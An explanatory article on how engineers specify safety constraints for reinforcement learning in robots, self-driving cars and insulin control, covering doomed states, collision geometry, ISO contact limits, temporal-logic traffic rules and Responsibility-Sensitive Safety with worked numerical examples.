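# Engineer-Specified Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning for Robots, Self-Driving Cars and Medical Control

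## What it means to give a learning system safety limits in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, or reward, for the results. Researchers apply it to robots, self-driving cars and medical devices. In all of these, engineers know some outcomes to rule out before learning begins, and the field of safe reinforcement learning studies how to use this knowledge. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as maximizing reward while satisfying safety constraints both in training and after deployment.

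### Learning by trial and error

At every time step the controlled system is in some *state*. For a robot arm, the state consists of the angles and speeds of the joints. For a car, it includes the car's position and speed and the positions of other road users. For a person with diabetes, it is the blood glucose level and the food and insulin the body has not yet absorbed. The learner takes an *action* (a motor torque, a steering angle, a dose), the system moves to a new state, and the learner receives a *reward*, a number the engineer designed to be high when the task is going well. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, the learner uses to choose an action based on what it observes. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a single drive.

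Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward as large as possible. This total usually gives later rewards less weight. It has the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. Penalties shrink in the same way, so a later crash counts for less than an immediate one.

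A reinforcement learner isn't told which action is correct, so it has to explore. One standard method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one. Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that such methods don't try to avoid dangerous situations, and that more sophisticated exploration, which follows one coherent plan for a while, could do more harm than random actions. A bad experiment in an Atari game loses some points, but a robot helicopter that experiments near the ground may hit it.

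Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) observe in *Don't do it* that an agent that receives a negative reward for an unsafe action would still need to perform the action to learn that it is unsafe. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, make the same criticism of model-free learners, which learn without predicting how the system will respond. These learners typically cannot use what the engineer already knows, and must commit some safety violations before they learn to avoid them.

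### What the engineer can say beforehand

Thomas and colleagues give three examples of states that an engineer would recognize in advance as violations: a robot colliding with itself, a car driving on the wrong side of the road, and a patient's blood glucose spiking. The engineer can recognize each state without knowing which actions lead to it, but the prior knowledge available differs. The robot's designer knows the exact shape of every part and can compute from the joint angles whether two parts touch. The car's engineer has a map and the traffic law, though the law allows exceptions, such as passing a parked truck. Glucose has clinical thresholds, usually 70 mg/dL at the lower end and 180 mg/dL at the upper, but nobody can predict exactly how a given patient will respond to a given dose.

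The *unsafe set* is the set of states that the engineer has declared must not occur. In practice, it can be a small piece of code that checks whether a given state is in the set. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines a system as safe under a policy if, starting from the permitted initial states, it never enters the unsafe set.

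An unsafe set covers only the dangers that someone thought of. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter whose programmers override the policy with a climb whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. They write that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could list in advance all the ways a learning system running a power grid could fail. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) gives the more everyday example of a cleaning robot that tries a wire brush on a stain and damages the floor.

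Some limits apply to actions instead of states. Kushwaha and colleagues list a maximum torque for a robot's motors and a maximum dose for a drug. Their limits on states include a minimum distance to obstacles and an altitude corridor for drones. A limit on actions is much easier to enforce, because software can reduce an excessive command to the maximum before it reaches the motor or pump, without having to predict its effect. But a limit on actions does not by itself keep the state within bounds. Several doses, each below the maximum, can together cause a dangerous fall in glucose.

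### Doomed states

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m to stop. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses this deceleration for hard braking in a test of driving models. If an obstacle stands 20 m ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car has not yet touched anything or broken any limit, but it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes fully right away. It will do so after about 1.4 seconds, at roughly 9 m/s.

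This is a *doomed state*, one that breaks no limit yet but from which no available action can prevent a violation. With these brakes, a car at speed v is doomed whenever the obstacle is closer than v²/16 meters, which is about 6 m at 10 m/s and 56 m at 30 m/s. A rule based only on distance therefore cannot separate doomed states from the others.

Researchers in several fields have identified the same kind of state and named it separately. Thomas and colleagues use the term "irrecoverable states", as does *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which calls them a major challenge for safe learning. The usual term in robotics is "inevitable collision states". *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines these as states from which every path the aircraft can fly ends in forbidden space.

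In principle, the engineer has to specify only the unsafe set, not the doomed states. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that the unsafe set and the system's dynamics, meaning the law by which one state leads to the next, together determine the doomed states uniquely. But computing them requires the dynamics, and engineers often use a learner precisely because nobody has those in exact form. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask the engineer only for the unsafe set and leave the rest to prediction. They assume that any doomed state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, so a learner that looks at least that far ahead can detect it. For the car at 20 m/s, a full stop takes 2.5 seconds, so the learner needs to look only 25 steps ahead at ten decisions per second. The assumption also limits prediction errors, which compound as the horizon grows because each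 predicted state is the input to the next prediction.

Insulin makes the assumption harder to satisfy. A pump can stop delivering insulin, but it cannot remove what is already under the skin, which keeps lowering glucose for hours. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL, which is in range, but 1.5 units of insulin have yet to act, and each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. The patient's glucose is heading for 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycemia, and a controller that can only give or withhold insulin cannot prevent it. If the controller can also tell the patient to eat, the state is not doomed, because whether a state is doomed depends on the available actions as well as the state itself.

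### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit allows no violation at any time step, while a soft limit penalizes violations or allows them up to a budget. Kushwaha and Biron treat the two as ends of a continuum. As a rule of thumb, they suggest hard limits where a single violation is catastrophic, as with a collision in traffic, and soft limits where the limit expresses a preference, where the system can recover (from a slight overshoot in speed, say), or where the learner is still exploring in simulation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide seven common formulations into those that use an expected value and those that require compliance with probability one, and they note that the second group usually leads to less reward.

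*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of humanoid and aerial robots, stresses that limiting the probability of a collision during an episode is not equivalent to limiting the expected total of violations. Suppose one robot arm touches its own body for a single time step in 10 episodes out of 100, and another stays in contact for ten time steps in 1 episode out of 100. Both average 0.1 violating steps per episode, but the first arm collides in 10 percent of episodes and the second in 1 percent. The average still gives an upper bound, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps. An engineer who wants at most a 1 percent chance of collision can therefore cap the average at 0.01, but that cap would reject the second arm, which already meets the 1 percent requirement.

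### Safety during training and safety in use

Safety limits differ in when they apply as well as in how strict they are. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers industrial plants, distinguishes safety while the learner explores from safety once the policy has settled. It reports that plants typically need hard limits in both phases, whereas standard constrained methods mostly ensure only that the finished policy meets its limits on average.

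Training in simulation prevents accidents during training, provided that all the learning happens there. A simulated robot can strike its own arm ten thousand times without damage. However, the resulting policy avoids the simulator's unsafe states under the simulator's physics. If the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s², a policy that starts braking 26 m before an obstacle never crashes. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the same car needs 40 m to stop from the same speed. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and it means the safety violation happens on the road instead of during training. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They suggested learning about danger in simulation and then exploring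 more conservatively outside it.

Learning from recorded data, or offline learning, also avoids accidents in training, because the learner never touches the real system. Wachi and colleagues consider it promising if there is enough data, but there is often too little on dangerous states, since competent drivers seldom get into them. Theodoridis and colleagues edited pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera scenes, directly in the vehicle's path, and found that six driving models trained on recorded driving reacted weakly. Even in the most favorable combination of model and hazard, a pedestrian standing where the car would be in two seconds, the model planned an unsafe path in 62 percent of cases. The car had room to stop. At the test's top speed of 40 km/h, it would travel 22 m in two seconds, while braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 8 m. A short round of extra training on edited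 scenes substantially improved one model's reactions, which suggests that missing examples caused much of the problem.

Most methods fix safety limits at design time, but *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed limit may become unsafe or needlessly cautious as conditions change. For example, a following distance that suits a dry road may be too short on a wet one.

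### From "safe exploration" to the current surveys

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in AI systems. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of the five, and Javier García and Fernando Fernández had surveyed the field a year earlier. Two of the approaches Amodei and colleagues sketched keep the system out of states where it can no longer avoid disaster. In the first, a quadcopter may try anything while it is far enough from the ground for a person or another policy to rescue it in time. In the second, it may dive toward the ground as long as a trusted policy could still pull it out of the dive. They also said that existing methods for avoiding rare catastrophes had not yet been tested with deep neural networks.

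According to Kushwaha and colleagues, deep networks have since become standard, and explicit constraints are now the usual way to state the problem. Wachi and colleagues complain that researchers have produced new algorithms faster than they have worked out how the different formulations relate. Kushwaha and Biron see a decisive shift since 2017 toward methods that need no model of the system, within the part of the field that takes its guarantees from control theory. They say the main obstacle to wider use is systems that have many dimensions or whose states sensors can measure only partly. Humanoid robots are an example of the first, and patients with glucose sensors of the second.

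### Where a limit can enter

An engineer can build a specified unsafe set into a learning system in four places. The first is the reward, which can include a penalty for every violation. The second is the optimization problem, where training can maximize reward while keeping expected violations under a budget (a constrained Markov decision process). The third is the choice of action, where a shield checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The fourth is the executed command, which a safety filter, often built on a control barrier function, changes as little as possible to keep the system within its limits. Kushwaha and Biron rank reward terms as the weakest protection, budgets on expected violations as stronger, and filters as the strongest, so long as a permissible command exists at every step. In their ranking, filters also need the most knowledge of how the system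 moves, which is the knowledge the engineer is least likely to have.

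## Writing a robot's physical limits as formulas

A robot striking its own body is the easiest of the previous section's three examples to write as a formula, because the engineer knows the robot's shape before training starts and sensors in the joints measure every angle while it moves. The engineer has to supply a function that is positive when two parts are apart and negative when they overlap.

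### From joint angles to a distance

Forward kinematics is the geometry that turns joint angles into positions. If an arm moves in a plane and has an upper arm of length a and a forearm of length b, then with shoulder angle q₁ and elbow angle q₂ the wrist is at x = a cos q₁ + b cos(q₁ + q₂) and y = a sin q₁ + b sin(q₁ + q₂). A humanoid's arm usually has seven joints and moves in three dimensions, which makes the expression longer but no harder in principle.

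A robot's true surface has too many details to compare with itself quickly, so engineers cover it with simple shapes. Spheres are the simplest, because two spheres overlap exactly when their centers are closer than the sum of their radii. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, whose control system a later section covers, use this function for a pair of spheres i and j:

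h = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − rᵢ − rⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the centers, which depend on the joint angles, and rᵢ and rⱼ are the radii. Suppose a sphere of radius 0.07 m covers each wrist and the centers are 0.18 m apart. Then h = 0.18 − 0.07 − 0.07 = 0.04 m, a gap of 4 cm. If the wrists move 5 cm closer, h falls to −0.01 m. A pose is in the unsafe set if any checked pair has a negative h.

The distance is more useful than a yes-or-no collision test, though both define the same unsafe set. It measures how close the robot is to a collision, and its derivative with respect to each joint angle shows which movements would widen the gap. Control barrier functions need that derivative because they limit how fast h may fall.

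Spheres fit long, thin parts badly. To cover a cylindrical forearm 0.30 m long and 0.065 m in radius with three evenly spaced spheres, each sphere needs a radius of about 0.082 m, so the model is up to 1.7 cm too thick. Six spheres need a radius of only 0.070 m but double the number of shapes. A capsule, the shape a sphere sweeps out as it moves along a line segment, covers the same forearm with a radius of 0.065 m. The distance between two capsules is the shortest distance between their line segments, minus the two radii.

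Kong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation*, describe a humanoid's upper body with seven capsules, one for the torso and one for each upper arm, lower arm and hand. These form 21 pairs, but not every pair makes sense to check. The upper-arm and lower-arm capsules of the same arm both end at the elbow, so the distance between their segments is always zero. Kong and colleagues chose radii of 0.06 m and 0.065 m for these capsules on their test robot, so h would be −0.125 m in every pose, and the constraint would classify every pose as unsafe.

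Engineers therefore leave out pairs of neighboring links. Removing the six pairs that meet at a shoulder, elbow or wrist leaves 15. The forearm can still fold into the upper arm, so engineers have to prevent that another way, usually by limiting the elbow angle.

### Joint limits and balance

A joint limit needs two functions, h = q − q_min for the lower end of the range and h = q_max − q for the upper end. If an elbow can bend from 0 to 140 degrees and is at 130, the values are 130 and 10 degrees, and the smaller value is the distance to the nearest limit. Because joint limits and self-collision depend only on the robot's design, developers know them at training time and, as Morton and colleagues note, often include them in the reward as penalties.

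Balance takes a little more geometry. A robot that stands still stays upright if its center of mass lies above the *support polygon*, the smallest convex shape on the floor that contains every point where the feet touch it. Morton and colleagues use four contact points per foot. Each edge of the polygon gives one inequality, and together they take the form

h = b − A x

where x is the point on the floor directly below the center of mass, and each row of A and b describes one edge. If every row of A has length one, each component of h is the distance to an edge.

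Suppose the two feet of a standing robot span a rectangle 0.24 m from front to back and 0.30 m from side to side. If the center of mass is 0.09 m forward of the middle, h is 0.03 m at the front edge, 0.21 m at the back and 0.15 m at each side, so the center of mass can move another 3 cm forward. If the robot then lifts its left foot, the polygon shrinks to the right foot alone, which covers the strip from 0.05 to 0.15 m right of the middle. The center of mass is now 5 cm outside the polygon, even though it has not moved. The limit depends on which feet are on the ground, so the robot has to detect that correctly.

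The static balance formula is also suited only to slow movement. When a person walks, their center of mass regularly moves beyond the standing foot, and the next step keeps them from falling. Requiring a humanoid robot to stay statically balanced at all times would therefore rule out ordinary walking as well as falls.

### Choosing the size of the shapes

A capsule has to contain the whole link, so its radius must match the link's thickest point, even though real links taper. Suppose a robot's two forearms each have a radius of 0.065 m near the elbow and 0.04 m near the wrist. If they cross near the wrists with their center lines 0.12 m apart, the gap between them is 0.04 m, but the capsules overlap and h = −0.01 m. The constraint therefore rules out a harmless pose, and a learner that satisfies it loses some usable workspace.

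Some contact is intentional, as when a humanoid needs to clap, fold its arms or hold an object between its palms. If each hand's capsule has a radius of 7 cm, the center lines must stay at least 14 cm apart. With each palm 3 cm from its center line, the palms cannot come closer than 8 cm, so the robot cannot hold anything narrower between them. The engineer can switch off the check between the two hands during such a task, but then nothing in the specification prevents them from hitting each other hard.

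The shapes may need to be larger because a moving robot needs room to stop. A hand that approaches the chest at 0.5 m/s and can slow down at 5 m/s² needs 0.5²/(2 × 5) = 0.025 m, or 2.5 cm, to stop. At a distance of 2 cm, h is still positive, but if the hand cannot turn aside, the robot is in a doomed state, like the car that is too close to brake. Motors also don't follow commands exactly. Morton and colleagues gave a trained policy a reference motion that kept the robot's arms apart, but the policy overshot it and brought them into contact. An extra 2.5 cm of margin would cover the braking distance in this example, but it would also apply to slow movements, where the robot doesn't need it.

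Kong and colleagues tested such a geometric limit on SEW-Mimic (named after the shoulder, elbow and wrist), a remote-control method that uses no reinforcement learning. SEW-Mimic points the robot's upper arms, forearms and hands in the same directions as the operator's. Because it copies directions and ignores limb thickness, a motion that is harmless for a person can make the robot's arms collide.

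To prevent this, Kong and colleagues added a safety filter. The filter places capsules around the pose the operator requests, pushes apart any that overlap in small steps, restores the links to their proper lengths, and converts the result back into joint angles. If it finds no safe pose, the robot keeps its current one. The filter also checks poses between the current and requested ones, because one arm could otherwise pass through the other between two commands. The number of checks depends on how far the arm moves relative to the capsule's radius. For example, a wrist that moves 0.30 m and has a capsule radius of 0.07 m needs five checks.

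In the test, a person performed a "rolling punch", rotating both arms around each other in front of the chest ten times in ten seconds. The filter reduced the share of copied poses in which a simulated Rainbow RB-Y1 robot collided with itself from nearly half to about 1.3 percent. The average alignment error rose from zero to 0.019, where zero means that the robot's limbs point exactly as the person's do. Computing time for both arms rose from about 0.8 to 4.0 milliseconds. That still allows 250 corrections per second, while the learned policies that Morton and colleagues used make 50 decisions per second.

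The test used one robot and one motion chosen to provoke collisions, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary work. The remaining 1.3 percent matters more, because the limit was fully known and the filter's only purpose was to enforce it. Kong and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the filter. They write that engineers can trade accuracy against safety by changing the size of each link's capsule, but they leave the best choice to future work. They used radii from 0.06 m for the upper arm to 0.15 m for the torso.

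### Contact with people

Engineers usually want a robot to avoid all self-collision. A robot that works beside people may be allowed to touch them, but how gentle the contact must be depends on the part of the body.

The main rules for factory robots are in ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One part covers the robot itself and another covers the finished installation. The 2025 edition of the second part (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be collaborative. The risk depends on the task as well as the arm, since the same arm may carry a box of paper tissues or a hot metal bolt.

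IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three ways for people and robots to work together under the standard. In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps a minimum distance from people. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people if the contact stays within limits.

The formula for minimum distance resembles the one for self-collision, with h equal to the measured distance minus the required one. ISO/TS 15066 defines the required distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any dangerous moving part, and allows it to vary. For example, if a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot's hand moves toward the person at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.64 m and the hand about 0.25 m. The required distance is then 0.89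 m, plus an allowance for sensor error. The robot has to locate the person with cameras or scanners, because its joint sensors only measure the position of its own arm.

ISO distinguishes two types of physical contact. In *quasi-static contact*, the robot can clamp a body part against something, such as a hand against a table. In *transient contact*, the body part is free to recoil. A force limit has the form h = F_max − F, where F_max depends on the body part and the type of contact. F is difficult to express as a formula because it depends on speed, the masses involved and how soft the body is at that point, as well as on the robot's pose.

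A standard approximation converts the force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring of stiffness k. If a robot part with effective mass m_R hits a body part of mass m_H at relative speed v, the kinetic energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the spring, so the peak force F satisfies ½μv² = F²/(2k), where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. This gives F = v√(μk), so the speed limit is v ≤ F_max/√(μk).

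With illustrative values of 4 kg for the robot part and 150 N for the force limit, the permitted speed is about 0.50 m/s for contact with a chest that has a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. It rises to 0.76 m/s for a free hand of 0.6 kg and 75,000 N/m, because the light hand recoils. It falls to 0.27 m/s if the hand is flat against a table and cannot recoil. The motors may keep pressing after the impact, so the engineer also needs a torque limit. A torque of 60 N·m is enough to press with 150 N at 0.4 m from the joint.

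Whether a contact is safe depends on its area as well as its force. A force of 150 N produces a pressure of 15 N/cm² through a padded surface of 10 cm², but 150 N/cm² through a gripper's edge of 1 cm².

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 draw on pain research. The bibliography lists a 2014 University of Mainz study of pain sensitivity at the human-machine interface, an earlier Japanese study of pain tolerance, and collision experiments at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. Pain is a cautious criterion because pressure usually hurts before it injures. ISO described the field as still developing and expected the values to change in later editions. In the 2025 standard, the annex containing the contact limits is guidance, while the annex on separation distance is binding.

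Engineers check the limits by measuring force and pressure with sensors, and ISO (2023) published separate methods for these tests. The tests suit a robot that repeats one programmed movement. A learned policy may approach the same spot faster the next time, so the measurement stays valid only if something outside the policy, such as a fixed speed cap, keeps later contacts within the tested range.

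### Robots that can fall

An industrial arm can respond safely to most faults by stopping and letting its brakes hold it in place. If a stop cuts power to a two-legged robot, the robot falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect, and a force limit on its arms does not prevent the fall.

ISO 10218 does not fill this gap. Its second part excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can access, and it does not cover the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. The standard was still at an early stage by mid-2026,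 with a committee draft under review.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel a person alone controls, and it leaves the integration of robots into a workplace to a second part. A study group of the engineering association IEEE has called for measurable definitions of stability, tests of balance and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls, according to The Robot Report. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while work on standards was less common and lagged behind the technology.

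In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without the physical barriers its earlier models required. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Sitting lowers the robot's center of mass and shortens any fall, but it takes time, and the robot must keep its balance on the way down. The same article describes legged humanoids as less predictable than comparable wheeled robots and a greater risk to people nearby.

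## Writing traffic rules, and why "stay on your side" has exceptions

The limits in the previous section mostly concern the robot's own body, which its engineer can measure in advance. "Never drive on the wrong side of the road" is harder to write as a constraint, because which side is wrong depends on a map, the law and what is happening on the road at that moment.

### What the ban presupposes

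Software can check whether a car is on the wrong side by testing whether any part of it lies in a lane whose legal direction is opposite to the car's. This requires a map of the lanes, a legal direction for each one, and an estimate of where the car is on the map. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If the estimate of its sideways position can be off by 0.5 m, the software can confirm that the car is inside the lane only while the estimated gap exceeds 0.5 m, which leaves only 0.3 m for drifting from the center. With a possible error of 1 m, even a centered car would fail the check.

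The map can also be out of date or incomplete. Cities change the direction of one-way streets, some lanes reverse between the morning and evening rush hours, and many residential streets have no center line, so the engineer has to decide where it would be.

Even with a perfect map, the ban on crossing the center line is too strict. Drivers may lawfully cross the line to pass a parked vehicle, to follow a marked route through roadworks, to obey a police officer who waves them across, or to get along a road too narrow for two lanes. A car that never crossed the line would wait behind a parked delivery truck until the truck left.

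Simulated driving tests deliberately include cases where the car must leave its side of the road. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. On some of them, a parked vehicle, an accident or a construction site blocks the car's lane on a two-way road, so the car has to use the oncoming lane to finish. A policy that has learned never to cross the line fails these routes. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their driving model had a success rate of about 69 percent across all 220 routes.

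Roadworks and police officers can also close a lane that the map shows as open. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Maps don't show police hand signals, so the car has to recognize them with its cameras.

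### The ban in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about time. In it, the plain ban is

G ¬w

where w stands for "part of the car is in the opposing lane", ¬ means "not", and G, for "globally", means "at every time step". A version that lets the car pass an obstacle could be

G(s → (b ∧ c)) ∧ G(w → F[0,10] ¬w)

The new symbols are:

- s: the car is starting to cross, meaning that w is true now and was false one time step ago
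- b: an obstacle blocks the car's own lane
- c: the opposing lane is clear for far enough ahead
- →: "if … then"
- ∧: "and"
- F[0,10]: "at some time within the next ten seconds" (F stands for "finally" or "eventually")

The car may start to cross only if its own lane is blocked and the opposing lane is clear. Whenever it is in the opposing lane, it must leave within ten seconds.

The formula checks b and c only when the car starts to cross the line. If they had to hold the whole time the car was over the line, a car already level with the truck would break the rule as soon as another car came into view, even though it had been right to start and finishing the pass might be its best option.

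Engineers have to define "clear" with a number. If the car passes at 10 m/s and needs five seconds in the opposing lane, it covers 50 m. An oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 75 m in that time, so the two cars must start at least 125 m apart, plus a margin. The software also has to distinguish an empty road from one its sensors cannot observe. If a bend hides everything beyond 80 m, c is false, even if the visible part is empty.

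Ten seconds is enough to pass a parked truck but not long roadworks. At 8 m/s, a car needs 25 seconds to get past 200 m of closed lane. The engineer can give roadworks their own time limit, but the software must then recognize roadworks, and each further exception adds another condition to detect correctly.

Engineers usually write rules for cars in *signal temporal logic* (STL) or the closely related metric temporal logic, because these also provide a measure of how well a path satisfies a formula. This measure, called *robustness*, is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the definitions. The robustness of "the gap is more than 2 m" is the gap minus 2, and that of "A and B" is the smaller of their two values. "Always" works like a long chain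 of "and", so its robustness is the smallest value at any time step. If a car's signed distance to the center line is 0.8, 0.3, −0.9, −0.9 and 0.4 m at five successive steps, the robustness of "always in lane" is −0.9.

This number is the same whether the car stays 0.9 m over the line for two steps or twenty, so a planner that uses it alone is not penalized for returning to the lane late. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a term for how long a violation lasts, with an adjustable weight. Raising the weight favors paths that spend less time over the line, even if they cross it by more.

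Rules about time are also difficult for a reinforcement learner. A policy whose only inputs are the car's current position and speed cannot determine how much of the ten-second limit is left, because that depends on when the car crossed the line. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues solve this by including the state of a *reward machine* in the learner's observation. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages that records what has happened so far.

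### From the traffic code to formulas

Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have translated parts of real traffic law in this way. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), they began with rules for interstate highways, such as following distance and overtaking, from German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. They later added right of way and traffic lights at intersections. A program can use such formulas to check whether a recorded or planned drive obeys the rules. Manas and colleagues note that encoding an entire traffic code is arduous and that researchers often start with a subset.

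Much of the difficulty comes from terms that legislators left undefined. German law requires drivers to keep enough distance that they can normally stop behind the car in front even if it brakes suddenly. A court can decide afterwards whether a driver kept that distance, but a program needs a number in meters at every time step.

The best-known way to calculate one is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. RSS assumes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it has had time to respond and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to reach. The required distance is

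d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking, and B is the front car's maximum braking.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 s. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The required distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving.

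For oncoming cars, the RSS safe distance is the sum of the two stopping distances rather than their difference, because both cars use up the gap between them. Each stopping distance includes what the car covers during its response time. RSS also assumes that a car on the wrong side brakes harder than one in its proper lane. In the passing example, let the passing car brake from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car from 15 m/s at 3 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration as before. They need about 20 m and 50 m, so the safe distance is about 71 m, well below the 125 m the car needs to complete the pass undisturbed. If a car pulls out when the oncoming car is 100 m away, both drivers can still stop, but at least one of them will have to slow down.

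A common criticism of RSS is that its parameters are judgment calls. In the following-distance example, raising the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the required distance from 40.4 m to 22 m, while raising the response time from 0.5 to 1 s increases it to 56.5 m. The proof that the rear car can stop in time holds for any parameter values, provided that the cars behave within them. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car needs 43.2 m rather than 40.4 m. If an engineer assumes the worst about every parameter, the car leaves long gaps and has to drop back each time another driver fills one.

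Halder and colleagues allow for this in their rule on following distance. The rule does not apply for the first two seconds after another car cuts in, so the car behind has time to restore the gap without breaking the rule. The engineer has to choose the length of this exception too.

### When two rules conflict

A driver stuck behind a broken-down car cannot both stay in the lane and make progress. Engineers could write an exception for each such situation, as in the formula above, but Halder and colleagues say that listing every combination of conflicting rules is cumbersome and often intractable. Engineers can instead rank the rules. Manas and colleagues describe *rulebooks*, in which the car breaks a lower-ranked rule only where a higher-ranked one requires it. For example, avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the center of the lane.

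If the ranking covers every pair of rules, a program can compare two paths *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words. It chooses the path that violates the top rule less, and moves to the next rule only if the two paths tie.

Halder and colleagues apply three rules to the case of the broken-down car: avoid collisions, make progress, and stay in the lane, in that order of priority. They give each path a whole-number penalty for each rule, which is 0 or 1 for collision, 0 to 6 for lack of progress and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. To let an ordinary optimizer handle the ranking, they combine the penalties into one number by *bit-shifting*, which means writing them side by side in binary. The lane penalty needs two binary digits and the progress penalty three, so a unit of lane penalty adds 1 to the total, a unit of progress penalty adds 4 and a collision adds 32.

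| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the car and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes, but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes with the most progress, but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stays in the lane and hits the car | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The best path is the one a sensible driver would take. Unlike weights that an engineer picks by feel, these weights also guarantee that a collision outweighs any combination of delay and lane-crossing, because the highest possible combined penalty for the two lower rules is 6 × 4 + 3 = 27.

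With exact costs, a path that violates the top rule by 3.005 beats one that violates it by 3.006, even if it violates the next rule by 100 instead of 2. Rounding the costs to whole numbers also prevents this, though the car may then accept a slightly larger violation of a higher rule to avoid violating a lower one.

Halder and colleagues tested the method with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average to plan three seconds of driving. The usual alternative, which optimizes the rules one after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51 percent of the scenarios. The method involves no learning, but a similar combined cost function could also serve as a penalty in a learner's reward.

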